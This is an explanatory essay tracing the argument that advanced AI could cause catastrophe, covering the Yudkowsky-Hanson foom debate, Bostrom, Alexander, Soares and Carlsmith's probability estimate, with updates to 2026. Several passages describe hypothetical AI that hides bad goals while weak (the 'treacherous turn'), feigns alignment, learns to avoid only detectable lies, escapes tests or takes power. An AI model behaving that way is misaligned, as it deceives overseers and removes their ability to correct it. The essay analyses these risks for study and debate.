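In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls realising that "Nature was allowed to kill me" even though he had followed the rules of science and had careful arguments for taking the risk. He compares his old plan to loading a gun, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger, with a clever argument for each step. He writes that there are also good arguments for stepping on ground that might contain a landmine, but they sound less clever once you have seen the explosion. He concluded that he had to stop and say that he didn't yet know how to build an AI, which lost him status among people who were impressed by code.

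Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing safety first was unlikely to finish first and would have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety ruled out most of the possible designs from the start, so it couldn't be added later as a separate part. He said researchers wouldn't see what the problem required until they forgot about their rivals. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in finishing sooner if your plan doesn't lead to a good outcome.

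Legg was answering a different question from Yudkowsky and Nesov. They were right that building a dangerous AI sooner doesn't make it any better, but he was also right that caution in one small group doesn't make other groups cautious. Legg did take the danger seriously, and later called AI the "number one risk for this century".

Another commenter in the thread worried that this reasoning could delay any technology, even the water wheel, until its inventors had proved it completely safe. That is a fair objection to relying on the last step alone, because it explains why a failure would matter so much but leaves the earlier steps to show that one is likely.

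### Goertzel's complaint and Bostrom's book

In October 2010 Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear logical argument, so he put one together himself. In his version, if someone builds an advanced general AI without a provably safe design, it will probably improve very fast and end up as one of the great majority of possible minds that don't fit our complex, fragile values well enough to keep us around.

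Goertzel thought this made sense if you accepted the premises, which he didn't. He used "probably" twice in one sentence, and several probable steps can lead to an improbable conclusion. His complaint was also justified, because Yudkowsky had taught people to go through every step from what the listener already believes, yet nobody had written the steps down in order.

According to Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry, his work on the intelligence explosion influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). Bostrom gave the steps of the argument the names that people still use, compared several routes to superintelligence, and examined the possible ways of controlling it one at a time. He also described what he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave once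 it is strong. This considerably strengthened the last step of the argument, because it explained why developers might get no warning.

Bostrom was also more cautious than Yudkowsky and wrote in his preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong. Academic journals don't review blog posts, but *Futures* reviewed the book under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015).

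### Alexander's FAQ

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, from September 2016, loosely adapts Bostrom's book for people who hadn't read it. It is written as questions and answers, so every passage opens with a question from the kind of imagined objector found in the long essays.

Alexander's main addition was a clear account of why the speed of progress matters. He invents an intelligence scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, a "village idiot" 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, though he warns that IQ doesn't work like this. If computers gain two points a year, they take fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein, which gives everyone time to adapt.

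Alexander then argues that the spacing is wrong. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people. So he puts the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, which shortens the last stage to one year. As evidence that this can happen, he cites the board game Go. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

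The conclusion depends on the spacing, which is a guess. How long a step took in evolution is also a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers, who can easily build some things that never evolved, such as wheels.

Alexander also illustrates self-improvement with an AI that starts by making forty breakthroughs a year, or one every nine days, each of which makes it 10% faster. He calculates that it would be making one every second by 29 March. The correct date is closer to 10 April, but he is right about the pattern, because the gaps shrink so quickly that any number of breakthroughs fits into about a hundred days. This result assumes that breakthroughs don't get harder. If each took 10% more work than the one before, they would keep arriving every nine days. Alexander calls fast self-improvement only "one more possibility".

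He also answers people who would lock the AI in a cave with no internet connection. For the AI to be useful, someone has to act on its advice. If it offers a cure for cancer, its keepers must either refuse the cure, which makes building the AI pointless, or inject millions of people with a chemical it designed.

### "AGI Ruin"

By June 2022, when he posted *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had stopped trying to persuade people of the argument's early steps. He tells readers that they should already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true. The post, which he describes as poorly organised, lists 43 reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle the full range of mental tasks people can, is likely to kill everyone.

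In 2009 he wanted an AI that had inherited human values in detail. Now he would settle for one that does a single enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The fragility of human values therefore matters less in this version of the argument, and his main worry is that nobody can reliably give a powerful AI any safe goal at all.

He gives two main reasons. Developers shape modern AI systems by training, which means letting a system act and correcting it when it does badly. They can't do this with acts that would kill them, so they have to train the system in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He also expects many problems to appear only once systems are already dangerous. One example is an AI that pretends to share its makers' aims. If that problem is about average in how early it shows up, roughly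 half of the others will show up after it, when the AI has already learned to hide them. The estimate follows from the assumption, but he says himself that "about average" is a guess.

He also argues that it wouldn't be enough for one careful company to hold back, because two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too. Someone would therefore have to use an AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show how much power a pivotal act would take. In his view, an AI that could do it would also be powerful enough to kill everyone, so no system weak enough to be safe can solve the problem.

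Yudkowsky's main example of how everyone might die is based on "That Alien Message", in which a stranger is tricked into mixing ingredients that turn into tiny machines. In his new version, an AI plays the trick on us. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts their shapes. He has a point, but predicting a protein's shape is still a long way from designing a machine that copies itself using sunlight and air.

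Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retold the argument for the general public in a 2025 book. Among specialists, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky bases his confidence about how hard alignment is largely on his own experience working on it, even though society as a whole has put very little effort into the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that the problem can be solved in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without one, they would need many attempts, and he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone.

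## Why did Robin Hanson disagree about AI?

Hanson thought a single AI was much less likely to gain overwhelming power suddenly than Yudkowsky did. On 18 November 2008, six days into their debate on Overcoming Bias, he listed the points they agreed on: machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. But he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

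Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts in a 730-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the bloggers' word for the jump in AI intelligence they were arguing about. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that it would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and leave one AI far smarter than anything else. Without such a jump, people could watch dangerous systems develop and correct them, and other AIs would limit what any one AI could do.

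### UberTool and the man who invented the mouse

Hanson began with a hypothetical company called UberTool. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of improving its tools in private until it could suddenly dominate most industries.

He then described the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people have been so far ahead in such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart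 much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because a mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change his brain.

Hanson also listed what affects how far ahead the winner of a race gets. The gap is likely to be large if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and small if competitors need each other's products or can copy each other's ideas. The first living things seem to have wiped out every rival form of life, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvements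 to itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

### Growth modes

Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. He argues that the human economy has grown at a fairly steady rate for very long periods, which he calls growth modes, and that a few transitions between them each made it grow much faster. His estimates, in round numbers, are as follows.

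| Growth mode | Began about | Economy doubled about every |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. If the next transition multiplies growth by a similar amount, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. In 2008, Hanson estimated a week to a month. He thought the transition would take a few years at most and would be well overdue if it hadn't happened within a century.

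Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold growth in a year. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected the whole world to speed up together. He thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. He guessed that this would take two to six decades, and he accepted the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that hand-coded AI was further off.

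Two jumps are little to base a forecast on. Hanson counted the arrival of animal brains and of humans as earlier jumps, but that still made only about four. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half.

### A mind that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky asked instead what causes progress. In his account, natural selection designed organisms such as cats and butterflies over billions of years, but the process itself hardly changed. The rare changes to it, such as the origin of sex, were so important that biologists date the history of life by them. Human brains then became the main source of new designs, but they too stayed the same while they produced science and technology. He thought people gave too much credit to the scientific method and too little to the brain using it, since chimpanzees don't do science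 however carefully you explain experiments to them.

An AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, it covers the same distance every minute. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially. He expected an AI's progress to be nearly flat if it wasn't clever enough to improve itself, and explosive once it passed some threshold.

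Yudkowsky answered the objection that improvements might get harder to find by arguing that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each step in human intelligence hadn't taken exponentially longer than the last. But this doesn't settle how much an AI would gain from rewriting its own code, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning by analogy and could draw only qualitative conclusions. Self-improvement can also produce exponential growth without an explosion. The world economy uses its tools to improve its tools, and it doubles about every fifteen years.

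Hanson tested this theory against history. If changes to the process of design matter most, writing and science should have caused the great jumps in human growth. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support. He also thought that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth by similar amounts, while Yudkowsky's theory implied that the first increase should have been by far the largest.

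These are good objections to Yudkowsky's account of history, but they weaken the claim about AI less, because no past invention rewrote the mind that made it. Hanson was also measuring population and wealth, while Yudkowsky cared about how quickly a process finds good designs. Yudkowsky had no numbers for this, so nobody could check his version the way Hanson had checked the one about population and wealth.

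### The outside view and the inside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, and taking the inside view means forecasting from a model of how the particular case works. Someone planning a kitchen renovation does better to ask how long other people's took than to add up the steps, because people forget what can go wrong. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for ordinary projects. The inside view worked for the first moon rocket, because engineers could calculate its path although nobody had launched one before. For something wholly new whose parts nobody understands that well, Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means working out roughly what causes what and drawing only the conclusions that have much more support than the alternatives.

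Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers caused that rise, so he argued that replacing them with better-designed minds that think a million times faster ought to speed up progress, though he couldn't say by how much. He also complained that Hanson's method gave the same forecast whether the next big invention was a superintelligence or a series of pills that each add five IQ points. Hanson answered that he had only given an overall estimate, without assuming any particular invention.

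Hanson also denied that he was relying on surface resemblances. Anyone who thinks about a hammer leaves out most facts about it. You need its size and weight to decide whether to carry it, and its length and whether it conducts electricity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Hanson thought the useful question was which simplification suits the purpose. His simplifications came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had invented his own.

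Yudkowsky replied that anyone who puts things in one category is already predicting that they will behave alike. You can expect Socrates to die after drinking hemlock because other people did, or because you know what the poison does to the nerves. He thought Hanson's argument consisted almost entirely of putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category called "singularity".

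Each had found a weakness in the other's method. Someone using the outside view has to choose which past cases count as similar, and that choice can determine the forecast. Someone using the inside view can build a convincing model of something that will never happen, without checking it against past cases.

### How could two Bayesians end so far apart?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Aumann's theorem about Bayesians who disagree, and Hanson had argued in a paper with Cowen that most disagreement is dishonest. Yudkowsky remarked that it was odd for them to keep disagreeing when they both believed disagreement "is not allowed." He thought their disagreement had to rest on intuitions that were hard to put into words. He also complained that Hanson wrongly thought he knew what Yudkowsky would say next.

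Hanson traced the disagreement to the simplifications he and Yudkowsky each used, and to how much each trusted his own analysis. Hanson applied standard methods to strange subjects, so he thought it was up to Yudkowsky to justify using unusual methods. At one point Hanson asked whether he had completely failed to communicate, because Yudkowsky had repeated a claim that Hanson thought he had just answered.

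In Bayesian terms, the gap in 2008 wasn't enormous. To go from 1% to 10%, Hanson needed evidence about eleven times as likely if Yudkowsky was right as if he was wrong. A good argument might provide that for someone who trusted its author, but each man took the other's refusal to be persuaded as a reason to trust him less. They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson thought the lack of past takeovers by small teams was strong evidence against foom, while Yudkowsky thought it was irrelevant because none of those teams could redesign their own minds.

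Economists and AI developers are now having much the same argument. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs differ more than their beliefs about AI.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. That year Hanson also wrote a parody, "The Betterness Explosion", in which someone discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at improving the theory, and ends up ruling the world. The joke is that "better" sums up what we like about many different things and isn't a single property that anyone can increase. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" was partly like this.

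In 2019 Hanson told the research group AI Impacts that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argues in its *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people will know more about the problem later and could use the resources for something else now. His argument depends on his forecast, because anyone who expects a takeover within weeks has no time to wait for a clear example.

Early in 2023 Yudkowsky told a podcast audience that there was almost no hope left. In an interview with the political writer Richard Hanania released that March, Hanson put the chance that a fast takeoff, or "foom", would end the world at under 1% (Hanania, 2023). He said this would require one small, barely noticed project to outgrow the whole world before anybody could react, and also to change its priorities completely on the way. Most innovations are small, he argued, and even farming and industry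 sped up whole economies rather than a single project.

Hanson also argued that companies are already superintelligences of a sort. Walmart can do far more than any one person and tries hard to improve itself, but it improves slowly and hasn't taken over the world. When Hanania pointed out that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, Hanson replied that economists don't treat thinking speed as a central cause of growth, and asked what the AI would run at that speed that would make it smarter. He thinks most useful knowledge is specific, like knowing where the pipes run in a particular power station, so a mind gets better mainly by collecting many small facts. His comparison with companies is weakened by the fact that a software company might be able to copy an AI overnight or edit how it thinks, which Walmart can't do with its best manager.

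Hanson has kept his theory of growth modes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, by a reader who still sides with Yudkowsky, quotes Hanson's 2023 summary of his position. He expected a transition some time in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had forecast a slightly faster transition and slightly faster growth afterwards.

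Hanson thinks disaster is unlikely, but he told Hanania that artificial life will eventually take over. *AI is Acceleration* (2026) argues that descendants have always become more capable than their living ancestors, adopted different values and won most conflicts with them, and that AIs will do the same. He expects wages to fall below what humans can live on once AIs can do nearly all work, and advises people to insure themselves against losing their jobs. He sees these as problems with the future in general, which AI may only bring sooner.

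He is also unusually calm about being replaced. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he writes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, and that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture. Commenters there objected that people love particular children and other humans, and that neither biology nor tradition leads them to feel the same about software. Hanson may be right that AIs fit a general definition of "descendant", but that is no reason to be content with them taking over. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* commented that many people, including Yudkowsky, would call Hanson's optimistic future doom. So part of the gap between Hanson's estimate of under 1% and Yudkowsky's of over 99% comes from what each counts as a disaster.

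### The 2008 forecasts in December 2026

Hanson wrote in *AI is Acceleration* that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society. We have learned quite a lot from them about his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, though. Yudkowsky has said that later events supported his views better than Hanson's, which is true on some questions but not others.

| Question | Hanson in 2008 | Yudkowsky in 2008 | By December 2026 | Closer |
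|---|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | Brain emulation | Hand-coded AI | AI trained on human text | Yudkowsky, partly |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Not far | Out of reach, after a jump | Several close rivals | Hanson, so far |
| Who builds it? | Many firms that share and trade | A small group | A few very large firms | Hanson, partly |
| What matters most? | Much accumulated content | A few deep insights | Simple methods and vast data | Split |
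| How fast? | Whole economy doubles in weeks | One AI leaps ahead in weeks or hours | Abilities double in months, economy doesn't | Neither yet |

Hanson did worst on the first question. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, while AI systems now do tasks that take skilled people a day or more. Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Paul Christiano, who also expects gradual change, took over his side of the argument. But Hanson's list of the beliefs he and Yudkowsky shared gave only two feasible approaches, coding by hand and copying brains, and developers succeeded with a third. They train large neural networks on huge amounts of human writing and then on practice tasks, without knowing in much detail how the result works.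 In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky scorned people who hoped to build a mind without understanding it.

Hanson has been more accurate about the gap between competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the best freely downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. He said leaks would keep a race close, and developers do hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and study each other's products. Size has also mattered, because a small team can't pay for a share of the world's AI computing capacity. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that this capacity is doubling every seven months. But Hanson pictured a broad market in which firms trade parts of minds with each other, whereas a few companies now each train their own general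 system.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about insights. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed everyday facts into a database by hand, because he thought an intelligent machine would need a huge stock of knowledge. Today's models did need one, but they got it through general training, not from anything like Cyc. In 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. This DeepMind program learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Hanson questioned how much anyone could learn about general intelligence from one board game, in an exchange listed on the page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. That was a fair question, but by 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions, which is much closer to the general mind Yudkowsky imagined than to a collection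 of specialised tools.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software ones, and METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. This is much faster than Hanson's deference to veteran researchers would have suggested, but much slower than a foom, and it is happening in several companies at once.

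Economic growth hasn't sped up along with AI capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable guess. Even at 10%, an economy takes about seven years to double. The slow growth so far doesn't refute Hanson, who gave his next growth mode a century to arrive. But neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that machines would solve famous mathematical problems while the economy grew at roughly its usual rate.

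Yudkowsky's central forecast is also unresolved, since he said only that the jump would come at some point. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so part of the loop he described already exists. But he expected progress to be either flat or explosive, depending on whether an AI had passed the threshold for improving itself. Progress since then has been steep and fairly regular, and it still involves people, chip factories and competitors.

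## Does a consistent argument make its conclusion probable?

An argument is internally consistent if none of its parts contradicts another. The case for AI doom is consistent in this sense. An argument must be consistent to be sound, but a consistent argument can still have false premises, and the more premises it has, the more of them could be false.

The bloggers' argument had seven main steps, and it also requires somebody to build a superintelligence, which makes eight. If a reader is 90% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%.

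| Confidence in each of eight steps | Chance that all eight hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

A reader who is 80% sure of each step in a long essay would say she agrees with the whole essay, but by her own figures the argument probably fails somewhere. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so its probability also depends on how many other reasons there are.

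### Why details make a story more believable

The rule behind this sum is that two things together can't be more likely than either of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported how often people break it. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. By this rule, the second answer can't be right, but 85% of the students chose it.

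Tversky and Kahneman then tried to get people to avoid the mistake. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so they asked another group to rate the two statements separately on a nine-point scale. Still, 82% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, with 36% making the mistake. People also make it much less often when they are asked to count cases, just as doctors do better on the breast-screening problem when they think about 10,000 women.

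Knowing the subject didn't protect doctors from this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked them to rank how likely various symptoms were in patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, and shortness of breath is common. On average across the problems, 91% of the doctors ranked the unusual symptom together with a common one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. In a group discussion, most of the doctors who had made the mistake were surprised and dismayed.

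Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits, as feminism fits Linda, when they should judge how likely it is. In a forecast, the detail that fits is often a cause. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, they asked 115 people, mostly professional analysts, about the following year. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other half estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although this forecast requires an invasion as well as the suspension.

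Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination or showing that something could happen, but can badly mislead people who use them to estimate probabilities. In a good story each event causes the next, so adding an event makes the story more convincing but less likely. The stories about an AI that tricks a stranger into mixing vials have this structure.

### Yudkowsky's own warnings

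Yudkowsky taught this research to his readers. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that the forecasters in Istanbul, who each saw only one version of the question, should have been shocked by the word "and" and cut their estimates to a quarter or less. He wanted people to "feel every added detail as a burden".

Yudkowsky once talked to someone captivated by the theory that universes reproduce through black holes, and that they have evolved to produce advanced civilisations because those civilisations make black holes. He pointed out that universes are more likely to reproduce for some reason or other than for this particular one. Evidence that they reproduce would not support the rest of the theory, even though the theorist tells it all as one story. Similarly, he asks a futurist who describes a nanotechnological war starting when China rejects a treaty how he knows that the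 country will be China.

One reader of the version on Overcoming Bias replied that a scenario can contain information. A forecaster who has never thought of an invasion of Poland learns from the scenario one way for relations to break down, and can reasonably give a higher estimate than a colleague who hasn't thought of it. This is a fair defence of doom stories too, since someone who can't imagine how a computer program could kill anybody may learn something from a story in which one does. But she should then also raise her estimate of disaster by any means, which must be at least as high as her estimate of the disaster in the story. Another reader thought people tell detailed stories to say that something like this will happen, but risk the audience taking the details to be the claim.

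Yudkowsky went further in October 2007 with *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, arguing that a story can't be an attempt at forecasting because stories don't use probability distributions. An author has to pick one weapon for a hero. To illustrate the difference, Yudkowsky writes about a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

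Yudkowsky thought that people treated films about AI as cases from history, without believing them. When he mentioned very clever machines, they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He had caught himself doing the same. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. He also thought that asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skips most of the work, which is deciding which of the countless possibilities deserve attention.

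He didn't always take his own advice. In the same essay he complains that *The Matrix* makes people imagine robot armies and "not a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers", but observation supports the second picture no better. Seven months later he posted a parable, "That Alien Message". He could say that he argued for the picture of superintelligence elsewhere and that the parable only illustrates it. That is a good answer for readers who remember the arguments, but the parable is much easier to remember.

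### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying together the probabilities of an argument's steps is "a doomed methodology", although in "Burdensome Details" he argues that each added detail makes a claim less probable. He gives his reasons in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped to create.

The main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and thought Trump had at best an even chance of passing each one. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver judged the later stages by picturing the Trump of August 2015, when he should have pictured a Trump who had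 already passed four stages and was therefore probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

The steps of the doom argument may be linked in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is a naturally dangerous technology. If it is, each of the eight steps is 99% likely, and if it isn't, each is 81% likely. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each one 90% and multiply to get 43%. The right answer is 55%, because if the first few steps hold, AI is probably dangerous, which makes the remaining steps more likely.

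Arbital adds that people prefer middling probabilities, so almost any outcome looks unlikely once someone has divided it into enough stages, and a motivated sceptic can always think of another stage. People also forget that there may be more than one way to reach the outcome. Trump never had to get through Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he won enough delegates in the fifth.

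These are good warnings about choosing the probabilities, but they don't make it wrong to multiply them. The chance that all the steps hold is the product of their probabilities, if each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold. One famous miss also doesn't show that forecasters who multiply do worse than those who don't, and according to Arbital, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. People often make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when events really are independent. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why, since in everyday life somebody who has succeeded so far often does keep succeeding.

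### How many ways are there to fail?

After Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin", people kept telling Nate Soares, who later wrote the 2025 book with him, that his prediction of catastrophe seemed to depend on an unlikely series of events. Soares answered that most possible futures ended in ruin and that survival was unlikely because it required many things to go right. He argued that there has to be a way of using AI that stops anyone from destroying the world, and a leading company has to know about it and have time to use it. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the company has to be able to tell their real solutions from fake ones. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

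Ruin is more likely if there are several routes to it. If there are three independent routes, each with a 43% chance of leading to ruin, the chance of escaping all three is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 19%, so the chance of ruin is about 81%.

But the routes are hardly independent, since they all need somebody to build a very capable AI with the wrong goals. If the three routes share the first four of the eight steps, and each has its own last four, the chance of ruin is 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reverse of Silver's mistake, in which someone lists many routes, slightly overestimates each one, and can make almost anything look likely. The post adds that people rarely do the calculation and just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough.

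Soares knew that his requirements were linked, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. He therefore accepted that the chance of survival must be higher than the product of the separate chances. But he didn't think the world was competent, and cited how the United States had handled tests and masks during the Covid pandemic. One commenter pointed out that Soares had also assumed, without listing it, that an AI with bad goals would certainly defeat humanity. If people might catch and stop such an AI, the chance of survival should include that possibility.

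The answer depends heavily on which outcome you divide into steps. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might give every step a 50% chance. If she lists eight things that must all happen for AI to ruin the world, she will put the chance of ruin at 0.4%. If she instead lists eight things that must all happen for the world to survive, she will put the chance of survival at 0.4%. One or the other has to happen, so at least one of her estimates must be far too low. Anyone who has done only one of these calculations should try the other before trusting the result.

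### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the whole argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 and later revised. He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report estimates the chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. It gives a probability for each step in the argument, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

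| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI that pursues goals | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They end up taking power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
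| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a short summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate from roughly 5% to more than 10% a year later. Because the estimate is the product of several probabilities, small changes in them can double it. Raising only the two 40% figures to 60% would bring the total to nearly 12%.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Carlsmith didn't assume that AI would improve very fast, that one system would get far ahead of the others, or that any system would rewrite itself. He argues that many competing AIs could together take power from humanity, just as chimpanzees have lost out to humans although no single human rules the world. By the rule in "Burdensome Details", an argument without these assumptions is more likely to be sound.

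The single probability for the fifth step combines several judgments, and two thoughtful people could weigh them and arrive at 20% and 70%. The step depends on whether people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it in time, and Carlsmith thinks they might well. Weak systems that lie or try to break out of their test environments would give people warning. But a company that trains an AI by penalising its lies may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect, and some companies may press on because they think the danger is small or the profits are worth it. He compares this with climate change, which governments still haven't solved although scientists first calculated the effect in 1896.

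*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question makes people's estimates too low. The reviewer would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is close to Soares's framing. Carlsmith discussed such worries in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He had added an appendix with fewer premises, some of them reworded to say that a step wouldn't happen, but he also warned that people who don't divide a claim into parts may not see how many things have to be true. He is right, and readers can at least see which of his numbers they would change. Yudkowsky has explained his near-certainty at great length, but not in a form that lets readers do the same.

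### When false arguments convince people too

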